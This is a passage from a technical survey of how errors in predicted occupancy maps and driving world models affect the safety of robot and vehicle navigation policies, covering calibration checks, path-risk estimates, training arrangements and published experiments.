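where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ cells, $\bar p_b$ is their average prediction and $f_b$ is the fraction that are occupied. For safety the sign matters more than the size. A bin with $f_b > \bar p_b$ holds more hazards than the map indicates.

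Seen and unseen cells need separate tests. Suppose the map gives each of 10,000 cells a 10% chance of being occupied, and 1,000 of them are, so the predictions are correct on average. If 8,000 of the cells were in view and 320 of those are occupied, the occupancy rate is 4% among seen cells and 34% (680 of 2,000) among unseen ones. The map then understates the occupancy rate by a factor of more than three behind corners, where the robot most needs the prediction.

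The test should also check calibration separately in each distance band, because depth noise grows with distance and nearby cells can hide poor calibration further out. Neighbouring cells often share an error because they cover the same wall or come from the same camera image, so 10,000 cells from one room are much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent cells. An engineer should therefore estimate the uncertainty of the result by resampling whole rooms or buildings rather than cells.

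Outside a simulator, a map made later and from closer range can stand in for the true one, as in Katyal and colleagues' training data. The later map covers only places that the robot went on to observe, and a glass door that the sensor never detects will be missing from both maps.

Calibration can also break down when the network's predictions are combined into a map. The standard update for occupancy maps treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot stands still and the network mistakenly predicts a 30% chance that a cell is occupied in ten frames, the update lowers the cell's probability from 50% to 0.02%, although the frames after the first add almost no information. A moving average, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, would stay near 30%. *Confidence-aware Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2016) criticises standard grids because their stated confidence does not match their actual error,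 and proposes storing a variance estimate in each cell.

A well-calibrated map can still be useless for navigation. If 2% of all cells are occupied, a network that predicts a 2% chance of occupancy everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but its map can't guide a robot around obstacles.

### What disagreement between models reveals

A single occupancy probability doesn't show whether the network was trained on many similar places or none. *Uncertainty-driven Planner for Exploration and Navigation* (Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues, 2022) trains four copies of a network from different random starting weights. The average of their four predictions is the occupancy probability, and the variance measures how much the predictions differ.

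If all four copies predict a 40% chance that a cell is occupied, their agreement suggests that similar cells are sometimes occupied, and more training data of the same kind would probably not change the prediction. Predictions of 10%, 10%, 70% and 70% also average 40%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, and more examples of similar places might bring the predictions closer together.

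Copies trained on the same data share its gaps. If the depth camera does not detect a glass door, all four copies receive an image of open floor and predict free space with almost no variance. The same happens if the training labels marked glass as free, or if no training building contained a low step. Models with different sensors would share fewer errors.

Some newer systems generate several possible maps of the same area and measure how much they differ. According to *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025), the maps should differ more when the robot has seen less of the target area. In one test environment, the unseen share of that area averaged 59% around the robot and 71% at the edge of the explored area. Where the robot has observed everything, the system should generate the same map every time, even if the observations were wrong. An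 engineer can check whether the maps agree on errors by measuring how much they differ at each missed hazard in the held-out places. If they differ little at most of these hazards, slowing the robot in uncertain places will not prevent many collisions.

### From cell errors to path risk

Suppose that a map of 100 by 100 cells misses 50 hazardous cells and is otherwise correct, so that its accuracy is 99.5%. A robot one cell wide crosses the map in a straight line along a randomly chosen column. If the missed cells are scattered independently, each of the 100 cells on its path has a 0.5% chance of being one of them, and the chance of meeting at least one is

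$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

Now suppose that the 50 cells form a single block, five columns wide and ten rows high, because the network overlooked one boulder. The robot hits the boulder only if it picks one of those five columns, which has a probability of 5%. The accuracy is still 99.5%, and the average crossing still meets half a missed cell, but each crossing now meets either ten missed cells or none. Multiplying cell probabilities as if they were independent overstates the risk nearly eightfold here.

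The difference grows with the robot's width. For a robot five cells wide, independent errors would give a 92% chance of a collision, but the block gives about 9%.

Clustered errors can still be more dangerous than scattered ones. The 5% applies to a random column, but a policy that favors short routes may steer the robot straight toward the boulder, as it would toward a gap in a mapped wall. A robot that repeats the same route will hit the boulder either every time or never.

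*Uncertainty-based mapping and planning strategies* describes another shortcut, which is to choose the path with the lowest sum of occupancy probabilities. For a path of 100 cells with 0.5% in each, the sum is 50%. If the probabilities are calibrated, the sum is an upper limit on the probability that at least one cell is occupied, whether or not errors cluster, but it can be far too high. Georgakis and colleagues judge a path by its worst cell, which would give 0.5% here, far too low.

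A better estimate accounts for errors that occur together on a map. The engineer samples many complete maps from a generative model, checks the whole path on each one, and calculates the share of maps on which the path touches a hazard. With 20 samples, the smallest nonzero risk this method can report is 5%, and a hazard missing from every sample adds nothing to the estimate. The most direct test, which needs no probabilities, is to draw many routes on the predicted maps of held-out places and count how many touch a hazard on the true maps.

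### Does planning with uncertainty help?

Results are mixed, and most concern efficiency. Banfi and colleagues built a search planner that treats cells between 18% and 75% as uncertain. When the shortest path crosses uncertain or unknown cells, the planner looks for a second path that avoids them, then drives first to a viewpoint that should show which path is open. From starting points near a dead end, an ordinary planner with a 3.5-metre range drove about 25% farther than theirs. From starting points with a clear line to the goal, theirs drove 10 to 17% farther because it detoured to the viewpoint. In ten runs on a real robot, their planner reached the goal seven times and drove 11.4 metres on average, while the ordinary planner reached it eight times and averaged 13.5 metres.

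Georgakis and colleagues tested a path score that included disagreement between their four networks, in simulated buildings where a reinforcement-learning policy chose the individual moves. Including the disagreement raised success slightly, from 43% to 46% on routes with sharp turns and from 49% to 50% on ordinary routes. But their score favours paths on which the networks disagree, because driving there brings new information. A cautious planner would penalise the same disagreement, so these results are little evidence of whether using it that way improves safety.

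Newer maps include more information about their own uncertainty. *RICH-SLAM* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds maps from radar, which gives sparse readings. An ordinary grid treats each cell as independent of its neighbours, so sparse readings leave many cells blank. *RICH-SLAM* treats occupancy as a continuous function in which nearby points are correlated. Its map gives a probability and a variance at any point, and a path planner can use both as costs.

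Choosing a low-risk route does not show that the next step is safe. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) uses estimated risk to choose the route and a separate check, based on repeated measurements, to decide whether the robot may make its next move. The experiments use fixed obstacles and an exactly known robot position.

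Banfi and colleagues measured distance and arrivals, and Georgakis and colleagues measured arrivals and path length. Neither group counted collisions, which is a serious gap. Bigazzi and colleagues tested a robot in an office, using reinforcement-learning policies to control its movements. On a route within one room, the robot reached the goal in every run but bumped into something in 30% of them. Across all five routes, it reached the goal in 60% of runs and bumped into something in 60%. The experiment doesn't separate bumps caused by the map from bumps caused by the driving.

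### The checks and their failures

An engineer can run these checks on held-out places before training:

| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Count missed hazards separately for glass, thin objects, low objects and dark areas | The overall rate is good, but most glass doors are missing |
| Assemble the map from true local maps and estimated positions | Walls appear twice, or overlap falls as the run gets longer |
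| Test calibration for seen and unseen cells and by distance | Unseen cells with a prediction of 10% are occupied a third of the time |
| Keep the robot still while readings accumulate | Probabilities move towards 0 or 1 without any new view |
| Score forecasts separately for each time ahead | A pedestrian fades below the threshold after one second |
| Try several thresholds | Every threshold that catches the hazards also closes the doorways |
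| Look up disagreement at each missed hazard | All the models agree that the cell is free |
| Lay routes as wide as the robot across both maps | The collision rate is far from the one that cell errors predict |

The held-out places must contain enough of each hazard. Even if a map shows all 50 glass doors in a test, the true miss rate for similar doors could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. A random sample of rooms may contain only two or three such doors, so the engineer has to look for more.

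## Training the policy and what it learns from map errors

Even a map that passes these checks has some errors, and how the policy responds to them depends on its training. An engineer has to choose which map the policy observes during training and which map the training program uses to detect when the policy has touched a hazard.

### Three training arrangements

The simplest way to train the policy is on true maps. The policy observes the true map and receives a penalty for touching any hazard. A predicted map replaces the true one only when the robot goes into use. Training is fast because it needs neither camera images nor a map network. But every cell marked free in training really is free, so the policy has no reason to avoid free cells that look doubtful.

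Xu and colleagues started similarly, with a policy that received obstacle distances and positions directly from the simulator. They then tested it with noise, deleted obstacles, delays and altered control response all at once. Its success rate among moving obstacles fell by more than 10 percentage points, and by more than 15 in the most crowded scenes. Map errors caused only part of this drop, since the delays and altered control response also contributed.

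Another arrangement uses the predicted map for both the observation and the penalty, as Bethell and colleagues did with their simulated rover. The program checks each move against the same map the policy observes and does not use the true map to calculate the reward.

Computing rewards from the predicted map gives the policy no signal about hazards the map missed. If two terrains have identical predicted maps but one has a crater that the network missed, the same actions produce the same observations and rewards on both, so training can't lead to different behaviour on them. If the policy also receives the satellite image, the observations can differ, but the rewards still don't. The same problem arises for a policy that trains inside scenes predicted by a model, if the model also supplies the penalties.

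The argument depends on a missed crater having no effect on the run. In Bethell and colleagues' simulator, a run ends only at the goal or at the time limit, so the rover crosses true craters unharmed. If true craters stopped the rover, the policy would lose the 50-point goal bonus and could learn from the loss, even if its penalties were based on the predicted map.

The policy can instead observe the predicted map while the program penalises it for touching hazards on the true map. Chen and colleagues did roughly this in 2020, but their map came from a simulated laser scanner, so the policy probably had few missed obstacles to learn from. If a neural network makes the map from camera images, the simulator has to produce realistic images and the network has to process one at every step, which slows training. Bethell and colleagues could have avoided this slowdown because their terrain images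 came with true hazard masks. They used these masks to train the network and measure the results, but not to compute the reward.

The policy should also train on maps of places that the map network did not train on. A network usually makes fewer errors on its own training images, so a policy trained only on maps predicted from those images will rely on the map more than it should.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

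Suppose that a robot can reach its goal by 20 short routes or one long one. All the short routes are blocked, the long route is safe, and the map misses each block independently with a probability of 5%. A policy that takes any short route shown as free crashes if the map misses at least one block, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The calculation is the same as for the gaps in a mapped wall. The probability would be 23% with 5 short routes and over 99% with 100. Lowering it to 1% with 20 routes would require a map that misses no more than about one block in 2,000.

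A policy trained on true maps will behave like this if some of its training worlds had an open short route. A policy penalised only on the predicted map will too, and its training log will contain no collisions with marked hazards. Further training can make the problem worse, because a half-trained policy overlooks some of the openings that a better-trained one finds.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. Suppose 20 routes take equally long and the estimated times have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one minute. The route that looks fastest will then take about 1.9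 minutes longer than estimated, on average. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value one would have expected without it, and further when the estimate is noisier. For a robot, this means treating a route that looks free on an unreliable map as possibly blocked.

Training on a fixed set of maps can also select for routes that cross missed hazards. The policy trains on the same maps thousands of times, and training reinforces the moves that bring the most reward. If the route with the highest reward crosses a hazard missing from the map, the policy can settle on that route and cross the hazard in nearly every run.

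### Craters and water

Bethell and colleagues' experiment tested what happens when the reward comes from the predicted map. They called their system COPPOL and compared four ways of making the hazard map, using images of lunar craters and of water. The plain network used a fixed threshold. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts of it switched off, and averages the predictions. The other two methods used conformal prediction, which here chooses the threshold on held-out images so that the average share of missed hazard stays below a set limit. One of them combined this with dropout. These are their average results:

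| Map | Crater pixels found | Marked pixels that were crater | Craters found | Water pixels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain network** | 10.42% | 44.59% | 60.49% | 94.78% |
| **Dropout** | 6.15% | 48.26% | 53.95% | 94.84% |
| **Conformal** | 42.97% | 26.63% | 72.14% | 98.71% |
| **Conformal with dropout** | 69.29% | 25.72% | 79.66% | 99.69% |

Dropout alone found fewer crater pixels than the plain network. Averaging several predictions can help estimate uncertainty, but it doesn't make the map more cautious unless the threshold also changes. Even the most cautious method missed about 31% of crater pixels, and roughly three quarters of the pixels it marked as crater were false positives.

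The researchers trained policies on four images from each dataset. They computed the reward from the predicted map but measured contact with hazards on the true map. On the lunar images, policies for all four kinds of map reached an average reward of about 200, and their success rates approached 100% after roughly 40,000 training steps. Reward and success rate alone therefore gave no reason to prefer one map over another.

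In the third lunar environment, policies using the plain or dropout maps spent about a third of their training time in true craters, compared with about a fifth for the conformal maps without dropout. For conformal maps with dropout, the paper reports an average of about 0.075%, with values often close to 0%. The 0.075% may be a fraction written as a percentage, which would make the average 7.5%, but either figure is much lower than those for the other maps.

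A rough calculation shows how much missed craters can inflate the reward. A reward of 200 equals the 50-point goal bonus plus about 158 steps towards the goal, at 0.95 points each. If a third of those steps were inside missed craters, a reward calculated from the true map would have given each of them −1.05 points instead of 0.95, and the total would have been about 95.

In the same environment, the policies using the plain and dropout maps moved closer to the crater rims as training progressed. They averaged about 6 pixels from the nearest crater, compared with about 8 for the policies using conformal maps. This is consistent with the policies learning to find gaps in the mapped rims. But shorter routes also tend to pass closer to craters that the map shows correctly, so the measurement doesn't prove that the policies learned to find gaps.

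The conformal maps had less room to improve on the plain map for the water images, because the plain network missed little of the water. In one of these environments, the policy using the plain map spent almost no time in the water, and the conformal maps mainly kept the policy farther from it.

The policy results are curves recorded during training, on the training images. The paper describes no test of a finished policy on new images. The results are useful evidence about optimisation because they show how policies exploit maps they have used many times, but they do not estimate the hazard rate on new terrain. They also include early exploration, when a policy's moves are partly random.

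The researchers also did not try the plain network with a lower fixed threshold. The conformal method without dropout in effect does this, with a rule for choosing the threshold. The safety gain may therefore come simply from marking more ground as hazardous.

They also added random noise to the distances the policy received at every step. Policies using conformal maps remained safer than the others, which they described as robustness to distribution shift. However, the noise did not change the hazard maps, so the test is weak evidence of robustness to new kinds of terrain or new missed craters.

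### What true collisions can teach

Penalties for true collisions supply the missing signal, but the policy can respond selectively only if its observations help distinguish real openings from blocks the map missed. We can illustrate this by changing the example with 20 routes. All the short routes are still blocked in half of the training worlds, but in the other half, one short route is open and the map always shows it as free.

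Suppose that the map shows exactly one short route as free. The probabilities of seeing such a map in the two kinds of world are

$$\text{all blocked: } 20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 38\%, \qquad \text{one open: } 0.95^{19} \approx 38\%.$$

These are equal, so the short route is really open in only half of these runs, and a policy that takes it will crash in the other half. If the penalty for a crash is much larger than the penalty for taking the long route, the policy will learn to take the long route whenever it is given such a map. This is safe, but the policy also gives up the short route when it is open, because it cannot distinguish the two cases.

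Now suppose that 90% of missed blocks are in shadow, but only 10% of open routes are. If the map shows a single free route, that route is then open 90% of the time when it is lit and 10% of the time when it is in shadow. The policy can learn to take lit routes and avoid those in shadow.

A policy can also learn from the map itself that several openings are a sign of a bad map. In this example, if the map shows $k$ short routes as free, the chance that any particular one is really open is $1/(k+1)$.

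The policy can learn any of these patterns only if they appear in its input. A map thresholded into free and occupied cells doesn't show shadows, but the original image might. Occupancy probabilities or the disagreement between several networks might also help. Without such clues, the policy can only learn to be more cautious everywhere.

The size of the crash penalty also affects which risks the policy takes. If the penalty for a crash equals the penalty for 100 steps, a 10% risk of crashing carries an expected penalty of 10 steps, so the policy will accept that risk to avoid a 20-step detour. A large enough penalty would make it take the detour, but too large a penalty can stop a policy from learning to navigate at all. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *NavG* that learning by exploration alone often caused so many collisions that the robot ended up standing still. They added examples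 of a person driving the robot by keyboard to the training data.

### A shortcut with too few observations

A policy also needs enough experience of a hazard to learn that it is dangerous. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, studied this problem with a simulated car on a grid. On the larger of their two maps, a belt of hazard cells lies across the direct road to the goal. The car has to cross twelve of these cells, each with a 1.2% chance of causing a crash, so the total risk is

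$$1 - 0.988^{12} \approx 13.5\%.$$

The direct route takes 91 steps, while the shortest safe detour takes 136. The car plans from a fixed dataset with $k$ observations of each hazard cell. It uses no neural network, only value iteration, a standard way of computing the best action in every cell from estimated probabilities. The point estimate of a cell's risk is the number of crashes recorded there divided by $k$, so a hazard cell with no recorded crashes gets an estimated risk of zero.

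An agent that maximised expected reward under these estimates took the shortcut at every value of $k$ and crashed in about 13% of runs. It took the shortcut mainly because, even with the correct probabilities, the shortcut had a higher expected reward than the detour (169.4 compared with 164). More data would not make this agent safe unless the designers also changed the reward or the objective.

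Another agent used the same point estimates but maximised its average reward over the worst 10% of runs. With correct probabilities, it would take the detour, because more than 10% of crossings end in a crash. But with up to 67 observations of each hazard cell, it always took the shortcut across the belt. With 90 observations, it still took the shortcut in 73% of the datasets, and it was consistently safe only with 167 or more.

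This looks like the optimizer's curse. After 67 observations, the chance that a given hazard cell has no recorded crash is $0.988^{67}$, or about 45%. The belt contains 329 cells, so a planner has many ways to build a crossing from cells that happen to have no recorded crashes. On the smaller map, where each hazard cell had a 10% crash risk, the agent that maximised expected reward also steered around cells with recorded crashes when it had little data. In some datasets, this took it through four hazard cells instead of three.

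Löhr and colleagues propose an agent that keeps a range of plausible crash probabilities, called a credal set, for each cell. It plans for the worst case within these ranges, again focusing on the worst 10% of runs. If a cell has no recorded crash, the top of its range is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. This agent took the detour from the first observation onwards and never crashed on either map. Compared with the shortcut, the detour lowered the expected reward by about 3% on the larger map and 31% on the smaller one.

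The method works here because the dataset has many observations of the safe cells. On the smaller map, each safe cell has 1,000 observations, and the worst-case crash risk over the whole detour is 4.6%. With 20 observations per cell, that risk would be about 91%, and the detour would no longer look safe.

The experiment uses no predicted map, and the car learns about each cell separately. A robot in a new place has no crash record for the cells in front of it, so it would have to judge them by how much they resemble ground it has seen before. The result still matters for training with true collisions, because if a kind of missed hazard appears only a few times in training, a policy may treat it as safe even though the reward would have penalised it.

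### Training with simulated errors and memory

Engineers can expose a policy to more errors during training by adding them to simulated observations. Xu and colleagues took policies trained in clean simulation and trained them further with noisy distances, delays, varying control response and a 30% chance of deleting each moving obstacle from the input. They compared a policy that receives only the current observation with one that also receives observations from the previous two seconds.

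The success rates below are averages over scenes with only fixed obstacles and scenes that also had moving ones. All the tests included the simulated errors, and each setting had 10,000 runs.

| | Clean training only | Further training with errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Without memory** | 92.85% | 77.30% |
| **With memory** | 90.54% | 94.08% |

Training with map errors helped the policy with memory but hurt the one without it. In scenes with only fixed obstacles, the success rate of the policy without memory fell from about 99% to between 66% and 71%. In scenes with moving obstacles, its success rate hardly changed.

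Xu and colleagues do not explain this odd result. It may arise because an input with no moving obstacles can mean either an empty scene or a failed detection, and a policy without memory cannot distinguish the two. A run also counts as a failure if the robot takes too long, so the robot may have hesitated rather than collided.

The policy with memory improved almost only in scenes with moving obstacles, where its success rate rose by 6 to 7.5 percentage points. Memory without the additional training slightly lowered the overall success rate but made the robot's movements much smoother.

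Xu and colleagues started the additional training in less crowded scenes and gradually added obstacles. This raised the final success rate by about 10 percentage points compared with training without this progression. They left out the most crowded scenes because extending the progression to them slightly lowered performance.

The tests used the same kinds of error as the training, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be with unfamiliar errors. Memory is particularly effective against deletions that change from one moment to the next. If the simulator draws each deletion independently, an obstacle has a 30% chance of being absent from one observation, but only a $0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$ chance of being absent from all five in the policy's memory. But a real detector that fails to recognise someone in a dark coat may miss that person in all five observations.

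### Guidance points and real detectors

Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with errors from real detection software. Their simulated robot, which steers like a car, received laser distances and the positions of nearby people. During training, the positions came in turn from the simulator, from the simulator with added noise, from a laser-based detector and from a camera-based detector. The policy could therefore encounter mistakes that simple noise doesn't produce, such as an obstacle misidentified as a person. The reward penalised true collisions.

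The policy also received guidance points, which mark possible ways through the obstacles. The software outlines each group of obstacles on the robot's map, finds the narrowest part of the gap between two groups and places a point in the middle. It then removes points that are behind the robot, out of sight or likely to mislead it.

In scenes with pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in 96% of runs with guidance points and in 80% without them. With only fixed obstacles, the success rates were 96% with guidance points and 90% without. Each figure comes from about 200 runs in the types of scene that the policies trained in, with the obstacles and people in new positions.

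Part of the benefit may come from choosing manoeuvres that tolerate errors. With guidance points, the robot passed behind pedestrians in 74% of the cases where it went around them, compared with 54% without. If the detector misestimates a pedestrian's speed, a robot passing behind can slow down, while one passing in front may be hit. This caution is useful even when the policy cannot detect the mistake.

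The laser distances also let the policy detect some mistakes. In one example, the detector missed a pedestrian standing close to a wall, but the person's rounded outline still appeared in the laser data. The robot moved slightly to the left instead of driving straight down the middle of the corridor, and kept a safe margin.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their policy with one trained only on true positions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detector errors contributed. Guidance points come from the robot's obstacle map, so a missed obstacle could put a point in the middle of a gap that doesn't exist.

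### Legged robots and the limits of simple noise

Training with bad maps has shown promise in walking robots. In *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with corrupted height maps. Some errors changed from moment to moment, while others lasted for a whole run, as they would if the robot's position estimate had drifted. The policy had memory and combined the map with what the robot sensed through its legs. The real robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers.

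That result applies only partly to avoiding hazards. A legged robot that steps on ground lower than its map shows can often feel the difference and recover, but a rover that detects a crater only by driving into it may be unable to recover.

The type of noise also matters. The easiest noise to add changes each cell independently of its neighbours. A policy trained on it can learn to ignore an isolated occupied cell, or to treat a one-cell gap in a wall as closed. But real map errors often cover many cells, because the network has missed a whole object.

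If a boulder covers 50 cells and the simulator deletes each cell independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that the whole boulder disappears is $0.3^{50}$, less than one in $10^{26}$. Every boulder the policy meets in training will therefore leave some marked cells on the map, so the policy may learn that a large, completely clear area is safe.

Training with independent noise also does not prepare a policy for a shift of the entire map, errors that persist from frame to frame, or a network that regularly misses glass. A simulator can include these problems by moving the entire map, keeping the same errors throughout a run, and deleting whole objects.

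A more realistic approach is to run the map network on held-out places with known layouts and train the policy on the resulting pairs of predicted and true maps. The policy observes the predicted map, and the program penalises it for touching hazards on the true map. The policy then trains on the network's own errors, with their real shapes and surroundings. If the robot's route changes what its sensors detect, the network has to make new predictions along that route, because a recorded map would contain errors from the wrong viewpoint.

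## Training on predicted future scenes

Producing new sensor data and a new map at every training step is slow, so some developers, mostly those working on road vehicles, replace the simulator with a world model. A world model is a network that predicts what comes next from the present scene and a candidate action. The action is usually a trajectory for the next few seconds, and the prediction is a video or a series of occupancy maps.

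A policy can train inside a world model. It chooses an action, receives the predicted scene and a reward computed from that scene, and then chooses again. A vehicle can also use a world model while driving. It can predict the outcomes of several trajectories and follow the best one, or give the forecast to a planner as extra input.

When a policy trains inside the model, a prediction error corrupts both the observation and the reward, as it does when both come from a predicted map. The error can also persist, because the model predicts each new scene from the last one it predicted.

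### How a world model hides danger

A world model can predict a safe ending for a dangerous action, for example by predicting that the car ahead will speed up just in time. It can also predict much the same future for every action, so braking and accelerating lead to similar scenes. In both cases, the predicted rewards no longer separate dangerous actions from safe ones.

A short calculation shows how much of the difference is lost. Let $h$ be the share of real collisions that the model shows, and $f$ the share of collision-free futures in which it shows a collision anyway. An action with a true collision probability $p$ then appears to have the probability

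$$hp + f(1-p) = f + (h-f)\,p.$$

If $h$ and $f$ are the same for two actions with true collision probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference in risk that appears in training is $(h-f)(p_1-p_2)$, which is only a fraction $h-f$ of the true difference. This fraction is 1 for a perfect model. It is 0 for a model that ignores the action, however realistic its predictions look, because the model predicts collisions equally often after both actions.

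### Predictions made just before a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured both shares for video models. Driving datasets contain few collisions, and drivers nearly always resolve the risky situations that were recorded. Because of this survivorship bias, a model trained on these recordings learns about dangerous moments almost entirely from those that ended well.

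The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings in which the recording car crashed. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received the current image and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. People then judged whether each predicted clip showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

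Two existing models, Vista and GEM, showed few collisions from any of the four starting points. The researchers also trained a new model, half on ordinary driving and half on dashcam footage that included accidents, with more weight on the parts of the image that contained other road users. These are the results for predictions begun 0.5 seconds before impact, next to those for 50 dashcam clips without a collision:

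| Model | Real collisions shown | False collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Vista** | 9% | 2% |
| **GEM** | 12% | 2% |
| **Trained on accidents as well** | 86% | 8% |

On 100 further clips from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, no model showed false collisions in more than 1% of cases.

By the formula above, Vista would preserve about 7% of the true difference in risk, GEM 10% and the new model 78%. With a crash penalty of 100 steps, as in the earlier example, a 10% risk would carry an expected penalty of only 0.7 steps inside Vista instead of 10, so the policy would not take even a one-step detour to avoid it.

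The collision-free clips suggest that the two failures are connected. Most often, the car predicted by Vista and GEM departed from the requested trajectory, for example by braking. In other clips, the two vehicles moved in step so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together these account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the remaining collision-free clips, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared. Vista and GEM thus often predicted a safe outcome by not carrying out the requested action, as one would expect from models that learned from drivers who brake when someone pulls out in front of them.

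The comparison is probably biased toward the new model, which was trained on other clips from the same accident collection, while the researchers used Vista and GEM as released. The recorded path also continues past the moment of impact, so a sudden stop may have revealed the crash. The 8% rate of false collisions comes from only four clips, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 19%.

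Using the predictions to choose between proposed trajectories removes the hint from the recorded path. The researchers took 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In each scene, two driving policies proposed different trajectories and only one succeeded. NAVSIM scores a trajectory from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. The average score was 0.637 with Vista's predictions and 0.783 with the new model's. Always choosing the better trajectory would have given 0.959. If every failed trajectory scored zero, Vista's predictions would have led to the right choice about 66% of the time and the new model's about 82%.

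The researchers also recorded six trials in which a person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy crossing the road. They later had each model choose between braking and driving on at selected moments. At 30 moments after the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose braking every time and Vista chose it nine times. At 30 earlier moments, when driving on was correct, Vista always chose to drive on and the new model chose to brake three times. The new model takes about 23 seconds to generate one clip, so it could not have driven the van.

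All these results concern video models, not occupancy maps. An occupancy model trained on the same kind of recordings may well have the same bias, but the experiment did not test one.

### Does predicted occupancy follow the action?

Bae and Kim (2026), in *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested how occupancy models respond to changed trajectories. They gave each of 150 nuScenes scenes nine altered trajectories that changed the speed, the curvature or both. A third of the resulting 1,350 trajectories resembled common ones in the training data, a third resembled rare ones, and a third were unfamiliar, meaning farther from their nearest neighbours in the training data than 99% of training trajectories are.

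Each model received four past occupancy grids and a trajectory, and predicted the next three seconds. The correct answer was the recorded future, redrawn from where the car would have been. For comparison, Bae and Kim also tested a rule that copies the last observed grid and shifts it to the car's new position. This rule needs no training and predicts no movement by other road users.

The table shows the overlap between predicted and correct occupied cells. The first column averages over different prediction times than the other columns do, so only comparisons within a column are exact.

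| Method | Recorded trajectory | Common alternative | Rare alternative | Unfamiliar alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DOME** | 36% | 33% | 21% | 16% |
| **COME** | 44% | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| **I²-World** | 50% | 41% | 38% | 29% |
| **ReCast** | 47% | 47% | 44% | 40% |
| **Shifted copy** | 43% | 45% | 44% | 45% |

I²-World had the highest overlap on recorded trajectories, so an engineer who tested only on those would have picked it. But it did worse than the shifted copy on every kind of altered trajectory.

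ReCast, Bae and Kim's own model, uses the planned trajectory to calculate where each future cell lay in the earlier grids, so the network does not have to learn this geometry from examples. Adding the calculation raised overlap on unfamiliar trajectories from 18% to 40%. The shifted copy still did slightly better than ReCast on rare trajectories and clearly better on unfamiliar ones.

The learned models use the action to some extent. When Bae and Kim replaced one altered trajectory with another but kept the correct answer the same, every learned model became less accurate. They also predicted each scene under two different trajectories and aligned the two forecasts, which should then agree wherever they show the same place. For I²-World, agreement averaged over object classes was 70% with common trajectories and 34% with unfamiliar ones. ReCast's fell less, from 65% to 46%. A forecast can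 therefore include or omit a parked car depending on where the vehicle plans to go.

This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning because a policy in training tries actions that the recorded drivers never took. If an unusual swerve makes an obstacle disappear from the forecast, training will reward the swerve.

The test somewhat favours the shifted copy, because the correct answer is also a shifted recording in which nobody reacts to the altered trajectory. The copy also predicts nothing in space that the car has not yet observed, whereas the learned models have some success there. An overlap score does not show how many of the missing cells were in the car's path.

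A forecast can also miss a hazard that its input did not reveal. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a recorded drive in which a car emerges from a side street. Given only the images from before the car emerges and a different trajectory, a world model can predict a plausible future without the car. To get the true outcome of a different action, they replayed identical scenes with that action in the CARLA driving simulator. They found that two video models' predictions failed to match it.

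The remedy is to redraw the later part of the recording from the new viewpoint and let the world model fill in the rest. This recovered much of what the direct predictions had lost. The method assumes that other road users do not react to the changed action, which is reasonable for about a second. An engineer who trains a policy on variations of recorded near misses needs some step like this, or the near miss may disappear from the training scene.

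### Where each gain was scored

A policy trained inside a world model can look safe when the same model scores it, because whatever the model leaves out during training is also missing from the test. Recorded logs show where the obstacles were, but the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. In an independent simulator, traffic can react to the policy and the policy's mistakes can build up, but the images and traffic are artificial.

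Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, argue that an optimistic bias in world models has held back reinforcement learning for driving. They refine an existing policy with what they call an impartial world model. The supplement to the paper's 2026 conference version describes a method for synthesising counterfactual scenes and a benchmark for foreseeing risk. Such a benchmark tests the model's predictions, so showing that the policy drives more safely requires a separate driving test.

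*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a video model that also serves as a training environment for a policy. The developers evaluate the policy on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes, so its score comes from recorded logs, not the world model. The world model's training data include crashes and other extreme events simulated in CARLA. The developers created these by changing how the vehicle or a nearby one behaved while keeping the map, weather and background traffic the same. Such scenes could help a model learn which changes result from an action.

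In *OWMDrive* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts occupancy three seconds ahead, a planner generates trajectories from that forecast, and reinforcement learning then tunes the planner. Sampled trajectories that collide or leave the road receive a fixed penalty, and training reinforces the others if they score above their group's average. The reward appears to come from the benchmark's scoring, not from the forecast. If so, a forecast error corrupts the planner's input but not its reward.

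On NAVSIM, adding the forecast raised the planner's score from 87.6 to 88.4 out of 100, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 90.8. However, the subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.2 in all three cases. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from progress along the route, which rose from 82.6 to 87.3. On nuScenes logs, the forecast lowered the average collision rate from 0.09% to 0.05%. Cheng and colleagues call the NAVSIM test closed-loop, although its traffic does not react to the planner. They acknowledge that forecast errors may carry over into the trajectory.

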